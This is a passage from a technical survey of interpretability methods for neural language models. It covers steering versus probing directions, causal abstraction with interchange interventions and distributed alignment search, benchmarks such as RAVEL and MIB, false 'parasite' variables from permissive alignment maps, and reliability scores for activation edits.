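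These scores measure control more than representation. A steering vector that strongly promoted the concept but made the text incoherent would score badly. The low scores for SAEs also depend on how researchers choose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and label the features, and found that SAEs then came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark.

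The gap also appears in models that process both images and language. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) found that a readout method called Emb-Lens could detect concepts but was very poor at steering.

### Why the best direction for reading may not be the best for changing

The four invented activations used earlier to compare erasure methods show how the gap can arise. They were (2, 1) and (0, −1) for plural subjects, and (0, 1) and (−2, −1) for singular ones. The difference between the class averages is d = (2, 0), because the average of y is zero in both classes. The best linear probe, however, has weights (1, −1). Although y alone carries no information about number, it rises and falls with x within each class, so subtracting it from x cancels variation unrelated to number. Steering along (1, −1) would lower y as x rises, which could disturb whatever else the network uses y for.

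Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the whole range between these two directions. For each value of λ, they calculated

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹·d

and scaled the result to length 1. Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. In the example, this formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1). A tiny λ gives the best probe, and a very large one gives the difference between the averages.

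A stronger push usually has a larger effect on both the target concept and everything else, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at the same level of side effect. They measured the side effect as the average KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences before and after the push. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families.

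In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering differed from the best direction for probing and was closer to the difference between the averages. When the researchers also varied the layer, the best steering direction was at least as close to that difference as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 cases. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference between the averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matched texts for probing and steering.

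This is good evidence that the gap doesn't come only from pushing harder in some directions, though pushes that disturb neutral sentences equally may still disturb a particular task unequally. It also supports Park and colleagues' distinction between directions for measuring and directions for steering in middle layers, where their theorems don't apply.

The result of an edit depends on the context as well as on the direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that for a small move along a direction, the change in the probability of words that express the concept is approximately a product of three factors:

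change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the move changes the scores of possible next words. In network B, moving along x has zero capacity. Responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the concept's words already have. For the plural verb in network A at (1, 1), it's 0.21, out of a maximum of 0.5, because p is already close to 1. Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the scores and whether each word expresses the concept. It is negative if the move promotes the wrong words.

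Across 50 concepts in four models, low capacity reduced the effect of an edit by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. Few directions could affect the output, with a median of 23 to 47 effective dimensions depending on the model, and these directions varied between contexts. Directions computed as differences between averages had 26% more capacity than those found by linear probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted the training of probes to high-capacity directions, median steering performance improved by 17–118%, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

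An edit can fail because the concept can't be expressed at that point in the sentence. For example, adding a steering vector for plural verbs is unlikely to produce "are" where the next word has to be a noun. Researchers should therefore test several contexts and several directions before they conclude that a network doesn't use a concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests also checking whether the concept can be read from the layer using the model's own output step. It found that steering with differences between average activations works when this is possible, and fails when only a non-linear probe can read the concept.

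The August 2026 study by Palit and colleagues suggests another reason for the gap, because a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B could fall sharply while the next word stayed the same. The smaller model Llama-3.2-1B also showed this separation between probe score and output for toxicity. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the components that contributed only to the probe still changed the next word in 25% of cases. The researchers removed components instead of setting the concept to a new value, so their experiment helps explain why steering along a probe's direction might fail but doesn't test such steering directly.

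For some concepts, a better direction may not help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that apply the same layers repeatedly, using a probe that predicted whether an answer would be correct. Its author tried seven ways of obtaining a direction, including the probe's weights, the difference between averages and three kinds of training. All of them changed the outputs, but not in the intended way. The evaluations were small, so the failure isn't conclusive. The methods may have failed because a signal about whether an answer will be correct doesn't contain the correct answer, so changing it can't supply that answer.

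## Testing a hypothesis about how the network uses the concept

If changing a network's internal representation of a subject from plural to singular turns "are" into "is", the network probably uses grammatical number to choose the verb. But the experiment doesn't show what else the network combines number with, or in what order. Causal abstraction can test hypotheses about these details. A researcher writes a small causal model of the task, with the concept as one of its variables, and maps that variable to a part of the network. The researcher then changes the variable in the causal model, makes the matching change in the network, and compares the two outputs. If they agree under every such change, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, because it correctly predicts what the network does while leaving out most of the detail.

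### Adding three digits

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The network gets the right total, but nobody knows how. One hypothesis is that it first computes the partial sum x + y and then adds z. As a causal model, this is

S = x + y

w = z

total = S + w

Suppose the researcher thinks that the activation at some location L in the network carries S. The test uses two inputs, a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 6):

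1. Run the causal model on both inputs. The base input gives S = 3 and a total of 6, and the source input gives S = 9 and a total of 15.
2. Run the causal model on the base input again, but set S to 9. The total is now 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source input and save the activation at L.
4. Run the network on the base input, replace the activation at L with the saved one, and let the network finish.

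If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 12, which isn't the correct total for either input. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

One successful swap is weak evidence, and this pair of inputs is a poor choice for a real test. Each source digit is exactly 3 larger than the matching base digit, so the prediction would also be 12 if L carried x + z or y + z. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the same source with the base input (1, 3, 5), which does separate the three partial sums:

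| What L carries | Output with base (1, 2, 3) | Output with base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x alone | 9 | 12 |
| The whole total | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |

The new pair can't distinguish y + z from x alone, but the old one can, so a good test needs many pairs. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million pairs of base and source. If the network's output matches the causal model's on all of them, and another location passes the same test for w, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

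This test establishes more than a probe could. A probe might read z accurately from traces of it in the activation at L. But the swap replaces those traces with the source input's, so if the network still adds the base input's z, it must be getting z from somewhere else. The test is also more demanding than mediation analysis, which would give L a single score for its influence on the output. The causal model predicts a particular number for each pair, and swapping the activation at a location that carries the wrong quantity will usually produce a different number.

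### Scoring the agreement

Real networks rarely agree with a simple causal model on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps where the network's output matches the causal model's / all swaps tested

IIA can be well below 100% even when the network gets every ordinary input right. The Stanford post describes such networks as having found good solutions that don't follow the causal model systematically.

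The score needs a baseline because an unused location can still match the hypothesis's predictions by chance. In the addition task, swapping an unused location leaves the total unchanged, which matches the prediction whenever the two inputs have the same partial sum. With random digits, this happens 6.7% of the time. If a task has only two answers and half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, an unused location scores 50%.

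Geiger, Lu and their co-authors applied the method to a harder task, judging how two sentences are logically related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Their causal model compares matching phrases, such as the two objects, and combines the results step by step until it has compared the whole sentences. A version of BERT got 88.5% of test examples right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. Using interchange interventions, the researchers found that BERT partly followed the causal model's structure, and they found no such structure in the LSTM. This result is more informative than the accuracies, because BERT could have reached 88.5% without following that structure.

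Researchers can also use the same swaps to train a network. In interchange intervention training, they adjust the network's weights until it gives the output that the causal model predicts, such as 14 when L contains 4 + 5. Researchers can use this method to build a network with a known structure, but not to learn how an existing network works.

### Finding a variable that is spread over many neurons

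The strictest version of the method, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own set of neurons, with no overlap between the sets. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) explains that this assignment is needed to specify where each variable is in the network, because two models can agree under corresponding interventions without anyone knowing that.

But networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other things. Suppose the adding network has a layer of two neurons with the activation

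(0.6S − 0.8z, 0.8S + 0.6z)

and later computes the total by multiplying the first number by −0.2, multiplying the second by 1.4, and adding the results. With base input (1, 3, 5) and source input (4, 5, 6), the causal model predicts 14 when S takes its value from the source:

| What the researcher copies from the source | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1.6, 6.2) | 9 |
| The first neuron | (0.6, 6.2) | 8.56 |
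| The second neuron | (−1.6, 10.8) | 15.44 |
| Both neurons | (0.6, 10.8) | 15 |
| The component along (0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, 10.2) | 14 |

The network computes the partial sum, but swapping whole neurons does not show this, whichever neurons are chosen. A researcher who swapped only whole neurons would wrongly reject the hypothesis.

Geiger and several co-authors developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. DAS multiplies the activation by a rotation matrix R, which turns the axes without stretching anything, and treats the first k of the new coordinates as the variable. For a base input s and a source input s′, the new activation is

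h_new = Rᵀ·[first k numbers of R·h(s′), remaining numbers of R·h(s)]

The transpose Rᵀ turns the axes back so the rest of the network can continue from the result. The researcher chooses k and the layer before training. Starting from an arbitrary R, the researcher makes many swaps and adjusts R to raise the probability of the outputs that the causal model predicts. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that weren't used in training.

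With k = 1 in the example, only the direction (0.6, 0.8) and its negative give the right total for every pair. A probe searches for a direction that predicts S, whereas DAS searches for one that has the predicted effect when its contents change, so a direction that the network ignores would score badly under DAS on its own.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a real network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It was trained to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The hypothesis was that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. Researchers found no sets of neurons that corresponded to these checks, but they did find the checks after applying a rotation to the activations of a layer.

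### Separating attributes that come together

A swap can change the target concept correctly but also change other concepts. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures both effects. It covers 3,552 cities, 986 verbs, 928 Nobel laureates, 799 occupations and 563 physical objects, each with four to six attributes, such as a city's continent, country and language.

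Suppose a method claims to have found the part of an activation that carries a city's continent. The researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", copies that part into a run on "Paris is in the continent of", and checks whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then copies the same part into a run on "People in Paris speak". This time the answer should still be "French". The benchmark combines the two kinds of test:

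Cause = share of swaps that give the target attribute the source's value

Iso = share of swaps that leave the other attributes at the base's value

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2

Scores have to be well above 0.5 to be informative, because two interventions that don't isolate any attribute would each average 0.5 (ignoring pairs of cities that share a value). Replacing the whole activation would ideally change every attribute, for a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0. Replacing nothing would give a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1.

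Huang and colleagues compared several methods on the language model Llama2-7B, including SAEs, an adversarial probe based on R-LACE, learned selections of neurons, and DAS. The most effective was a new version of DAS that they trained to meet both requirements at once. The test data contained either new entities or new prompts, so this method hadn't simply memorised its examples. However, its training objective is close to what the benchmark measures, which gave it an advantage over methods with other aims. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they reconstruct activations imperfectly, so an edit through an SAE also makes unintended changes.

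A score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed. A city's country determines its continent, so it may be impossible to change the model's country for Paris to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe. Huang and colleagues point out that if no method can separate two attributes, the reason may be how the model organises its knowledge.

### A wider benchmark for causal variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), extended such comparisons to four tasks and five models. One track tests methods for finding circuits. The other tests methods for locating a variable from a given causal model in the network. Entrants submit a location in the network and a function that splits the activation there into features, and the benchmark measures whether swapping the features for that variable changes the output as the causal model predicts.

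DAS located variables best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. This fits the results from RAVEL and the evidence that directions found with labels work better than SAE features for a known concept.

One hypothesis in the benchmark concerns carrying in two-digit addition. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 27 + 64 = 91, where the ones digits add up to 11 and the 1 carries over. In 18 + 11 = 29 nothing carries, so copying the carry variable from this sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The language model Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, but DAS with a rotation couldn't find a carry variable in it.

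*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods involving non-linear functions brought "substantial improvements" in the variable track of a later competition that used the benchmark. These methods may be finding variables that a rotation misses, but they may also be flexible enough to pass the test whatever the network does.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed how serious the second possibility is. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they point out that nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Any reversible function, which they call an alignment map, can re-describe the activations before the swap and convert them back afterwards. They prove that if researchers may use any such map, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

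- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

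The assumptions are fairly weak. The second almost always holds, and the third seems to hold in practice, though it can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies.

The adding network shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose the network computes y + z first and then adds x, so the hypothesis about x + y is false. Since different inputs produce different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activation, calculate x + y itself, and put the result in its own coordinate. The researcher then copies that coordinate's value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5). The map has to convert the result back into an activation that makes the network output 14, and one like the activation for (4, 5, 5) will do. The network then adds 5 + 5, adds 4, and outputs 14. It passes the test for an algorithm it doesn't use, because the map computed x + y.

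This is the causal version of an old problem with probes. Pimentel and colleagues argued that a strong enough probe can find any concept that the input determines. This paper, which Tiago Pimentel co-wrote, explicitly revives that debate. A powerful alignment map can compute a variable just as a powerful probe can, even though interventions were supposed to settle the debate by showing what the network uses.

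#### The experiments on untrained networks

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on two tasks.

The first test used a version of the task with two pairs of objects and a small network that solved it with over 99% accuracy. With rotations, IIA for the separate checks fell substantially in the third layer, as found earlier, which suggested that the checks were easier to locate in earlier layers. With a non-linear map, however, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

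The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical input was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right answer was "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names in one inner variable and uses that variable to choose the answer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size tested.

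These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model has no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi, so a perfect score can't be evidence that a model has one. But even with the flexible maps, IIA stayed around 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object in full before making any comparison. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, since the activations did seem to contain the first object.

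A linear map may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find variables that the network doesn't encode. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how much to restrict the map.

### Keeping the map simple

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent concepts linearly. Some results from Pythia support this. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map had almost perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy, as one would expect from a method that detects what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map may also have learned part of the task itself,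 since its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

Geiger, Harding and Icard add that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have them. Most researchers have searched with linear methods, which weakens this evidence.

Another option is to report IIA for maps of increasing complexity, as Pareto probing reports accuracy for probes of increasing complexity. Researchers have also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction. Both approaches show the trade-off but don't determine how complex a map should be.

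#### False variables from linear maps

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter et al. show that even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. Suppose an activation is (g, n), where g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the network writes a plural verb if n is positive. "The man next to the counter" produces (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" produces (1, −1), so the network writes "is" after both. A false hypothesis about this network is that it writes "is" for men and "are" for women.

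If k = 1 and the researcher may use any reversible linear map, the swap has the form

h_new = h(s) + (r·h(s′) − r·h(s))·v

where r is the direction that reads the variable and v is the direction that writes it. The only restriction is that r·v = 1. With r = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), copying from the woman's sentence into the man's changes (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The verb becomes plural, as the false hypothesis predicts. The map has read gender and used it to push on number, which the network never does.

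A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. Its best option here is the direction halfway between g and n, which moves the activation only to (0, 0), where the network's output favors neither answer. Rotations are therefore less likely to give false positives, but they can also be too strict. In the toy network for number and tense, the direction for measuring number was (1, 0), and the direction for changing it without disturbing tense was (1, −0.75). A linear map can use that pair because their dot product is 1, but a rotation can't.

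The paper calls such a false variable a parasite feature. It proves that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction clearly separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the activations within each group are close enough together. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The paper treats the subspace illusion, an earlier finding about misleading swaps, as a special case.

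They then tested a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation, then applies a general linear map to two of the new coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, they also used it to locate the carry variable, which they had missed with rotations.

Several checks suggest that the carry variable was false too. When the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The researchers caution that other parts of the model might have compensated, so this check isn't conclusive alone. But with the same kind of map, they could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying a one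 would never do.

The geometry supported the same conclusion. The researchers moved activations around the plane they had found using the map and recorded the outputs. In both suspicious cases, the inputs differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. When they repeated this for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

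These results make a high score in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark harder to interpret, because an entrant could raise it by finding either a more accurate map or a more permissive one. As a precaution, researchers can run the same search with a causal model known to be false, and again on an untrained network. If those searches also succeed, success with the preferred hypothesis is little evidence for it.

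### Predicting new cases

A map that performs the computation in place of the network has to learn it from examples, so it may fail on examples of a different kind. Sutter, Minder and their co-authors found that maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the names hadn't appeared in training. Ordinary held-out data is therefore not enough to test a map, just as it isn't for probes.

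Even a test with deliberately different inputs covers only some possible inputs. In an online discussion of a "small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability", one commenter points out that a causal model can be valid for every input in a given set and fail on the next one. Researchers therefore have to make some assumption about how networks behave on untested inputs.

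Geiger, Harding and Icard make generalisation central to their reply. They compare the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that physical systems trivially implement computations if "implement" is defined loosely enough. Chalmers had responded that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that this requirement doesn't rule out trivial implementations if researchers may divide the system into parts however they like.

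Surprisingly, they keep the definition that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some re-description of the network, and they accept any re-description at all. Even with a contrived re-description, researchers could in principle work out how to change the activations to get any output that the algorithm predicts, though the re-description may lack explanatory value.

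They illustrate this with the task about two pairs of objects. The algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B₁), checks whether the second pair matches (B₂), and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are the same. A different circuit might store only B₁ and the final answer, computing the answer directly from all four objects. Since B₁ and the answer determine B₂, a re-description of this circuit contains both B₁ and B₂, and the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm. But the circuit doesn't use its stored B₁ to get the answer. To change B₁ while keeping B₂ the same, the researcher has to overwrite the answer too, so the intervention performs the comparison the circuit was supposed to perform.

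Geiger and his co-authors think a good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs and after further training. If a child who compares shapes and faces uses the algorithm, the child should also succeed with arrows, because only the objects have changed. They cite similar evidence from language models. Researchers who located causal variables with linear maps could better predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as judging whether a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

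This seems the right standard for someone who wants to know how a network works. It also means passing an interchange test isn't enough to show that a network represents a concept, since the authors accept that a causal role found through a contrived map may explain very little. But their standard leaves open how far a test should depart from the training data. A variable that works for dollars and lira may fail for temperatures, and whether that matters depends on how general the original claim was.

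The choice of algorithm also affects whether the network can misrepresent anything. Suppose a network nearly always follows the algorithm for two pairs but treats one mismatched pair as a match. A more complicated algorithm with that exception built in would fit the network perfectly. But under that algorithm the network has made no mistake, because its variable has the value that the algorithm assigns. To say that the network gave the wrong answer because it misrepresented the pair, a researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly less well.

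## Checking that the intervention changed only the concept

Harding's conditions require an edit to change the target concept and leave control properties unchanged, but researchers still need to measure how closely an edit meets them. They can do much of this by examining the edited activation before running the rest of the network.

### Scoring an edit with separate probes

You can't check whether an edit worked by using the same probe that guided it. A gradient method, for example, changes the activation until its probe gives the desired output, so that probe will nearly always indicate success. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) instead uses separate validation probes trained on different data. One predicts the target concept, and the others predict control properties.

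Each score compares two of a probe's predictions using the total variation distance:

δ(p, q) = half the sum of |p − q| over the possible values

This is 0 when the predictions match and 1 when they have no overlap.

Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target concept. After a counterfactual intervention, the validation probe should be certain of the new value. After erasure, it should give every value the same probability. If P* is the ideal prediction, P is the actual one and k is the number of possible values, then

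completeness of a counterfactual intervention = 1 − δ(P, P*)

completeness of erasure = 1 − [k/(k − 1)]·δ(P, P*)

The factor k/(k − 1) puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, because no prediction can be further than 1 − 1/k from equal probabilities.

Intervention selectivity measures how well the edit preserved a control property. (It is unrelated to a probe's selectivity, which involves random labels.) If the validation probe for that property predicts p before the edit and p′ afterwards, then

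selectivity = 1 − δ(p′, p)/m

where m is the largest change that was possible from p. For a property with two values, m is the larger of the two original probabilities. With several control properties, researchers average their scores.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but the harmonic mean stays low because its completeness is low.

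### Scores for the toy network

Suppose we use the toy network's number and tense probes as validation probes. Projecting (1, 1) to (0, 1) makes the number probe return exactly 0.5, so completeness is 1. The tense probe's output falls from 0.943 to 0.832, a distance of 0.111. Selectivity is therefore 1 − 0.111/0.943, or 0.88, and reliability is 0.94.

| Edit | Activation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Network B, P(plural verb) |
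|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure that changes nothing | (1, 1) | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Projection | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Erasure with tense kept steady | (0, 1.75) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Reflection | (−1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Reflection with tense kept steady | (−1, 2.5) | 0.88 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| Reflection at four times the strength | (−4, 1) | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

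The stronger reflection is more complete but has almost no selectivity. The scores show this trade-off, whereas network A's output would show only that the verb had changed.

The edit to (0, 1.75) gets a perfect score, but reliability covers only the properties that researchers have chosen to check. The edit also raises network B's probability of a plural verb from 0.95 to 0.995, because B depends only on y, which the edit raised to keep the tense probe steady. Since y may carry a property that nobody probed for, a researcher who trusted the score could wrongly attribute the change in B to the information in x. An extra validation probe that used y, such as sigmoid(2y), would have given a selectivity of 0.90 and revealed the problem.

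### Erasure and counterfactual edits compared

Canby and colleagues scored six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with the verb hidden. The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject (singular or plural). The control property was the grammatical number of any other noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The selectivity scores are based on a minority of the data, because about 83% of the sentences had no such noun.

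They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes that guided the edits, 40% to train the validation probes, and 20% for testing. For the validation probes, they chose sentences in which the two properties were independent, so that a probe for one couldn't rely on the other. They left the correlation in the data for the edits because researchers can't always remove it in practice.

In the last layer, the validation probes were right 99.4% of the time about the subject and 88.4% about the other noun. The table gives each method's scores at the strength where it was most reliable:

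| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (several attacks combined) | Gradient counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

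AlterRep was the most reliable method only in the last three of BERT's 12 layers. The gradient methods did better in the first nine, possibly because BERT encodes grammatical number less linearly there. The best method may therefore depend on the layer.

INLP and AlterRep give the clearest comparison of erasure and counterfactual interventions, because both used the same linear probes in this experiment. Removing number with INLP had a completeness of 0.33, while reversing it with AlterRep scored 1.00. Canby and colleagues suggest that the low score comes from erasure itself, which has no natural activation as its target. If an edit makes "boy" plural, the sentence with "boys" shows what the activation should look like, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The validation probes were therefore never trained on anything similar to an erased activation.

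That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. The main validation probes were MLPs, while INLP and R-LACE are designed to stop only linear probes. With linear validation probes, both erasure methods had higher completeness, but the ranking of the methods by reliability didn't change.

The ideal of equal probabilities is also debatable, because about 70% of the subjects in the test data were singular. If a validation probe gave singular a probability of about 70% once the information was gone, even perfect erasure would get a completeness of only 0.60. Canby and colleagues respond that neither the network nor the probe has trained on erased activations, so neither has had a chance to learn to do this. They didn't test mean projection or LEACE, which remove far fewer directions than INLP. The results are therefore a good reason to distrust INLP and R-LACE, but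 a weaker reason to give up erasure.

They also passed the edited last-layer activations to BERT's output step. Before any edit, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. At most strengths, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time, as reversing the subject's number should. The gradient methods could also do this, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity was much lower. A researcher who picked the strength with the largest effect on the output would have picked an edit that also changed the other noun's number.

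### Results on Llama and Pythia

Khorasani and colleagues used the same scores to evaluate HDMI, their probe-free gradient method, in the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. These are the results for number in Wikipedia sentences, with completeness, selectivity and reliability in that order:

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
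| AlterRep | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.53 / 0.61 |

(Another table in the paper gives PGD identical scores on both models, so one of its entries for Pythia is probably a mistake.)

When the researchers raised the new verb's score in Llama without also lowering the original verb's, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74 and selectivity barely changed.

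They also tested the methods on CausalGym, a benchmark of sentence pairs that each differ in one grammatical feature. HDMI was usually among the most reliable methods, but on one test with Llama its reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

Some of the perfect selectivity scores may be very weak evidence that the intervention changed only the concept. On the test for gender, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 in both models. The control property was the type of the most recent preposition, but a typical sentence, "John walked because", contains no preposition. If a control property never varies in the data, its probe can't detect damage to that property.

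The validation probes partly address the objection that HDMI is a circular test, because they measure the encoding of number separately from the verb. But the evidence comes only from the last layer, where the subject's number and the choice of verb are hard to tell apart.

### Activations the network never produces

Researchers train validation probes on natural activations, the ones that real inputs produce. An edited activation may lie outside their range, and then the probes and later layers may not respond to it normally.

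Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping coordinates between natural activations can easily produce one outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that such swaps always stay inside a convex shape only if it is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

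They also tested three ways of editing activations in language models: adding the difference between averages, reconstructing activations with an SAE, and swapping a subspace found by DAS. They compared sets of activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. For each technique, edited activations were farther from natural ones than comparable sets of natural activations were from each other.

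Unnatural activations don't always matter. If the later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 1 to 5 has no effect on what they compute. But an edit can also switch on a part of the network that no real input uses. In an example from the paper, the activation is (a, b, c, d), and the next layer has three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

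The network outputs "A" if the sum of the units is positive and "B" otherwise. The edit adds the average difference between A and B activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second example | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first example | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
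| B, second example | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first example, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second example, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits produce the predicted answer. But in the first example, the answer changes only because of unit 3, which is off for every natural input, so we learn little from it about how the network normally recognises A.

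One way to detect this is to list the units that are active after the edit but never on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, then checking whether the effect remains. In the first example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which switches off unit 3 and changes the answer back to B.

But this second check can be too strict. The point (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is halfway between the two natural A activations, yet the network doesn't classify it as A. A mixture of natural activations may be unnatural, so an effect that disappears at such a point may still be real.

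An unnatural edit can also seem harmless in some contexts but not in others. In an extended version of the example, the edit produces "A" in some contexts, but in others it produces a third answer, "C", which no natural activation would produce there. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones.

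They also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to DAS training. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited activation and the average of the natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task, training the alignment on this penalty alone made it work better on new classes. They warn that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

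### Later layers that compensate

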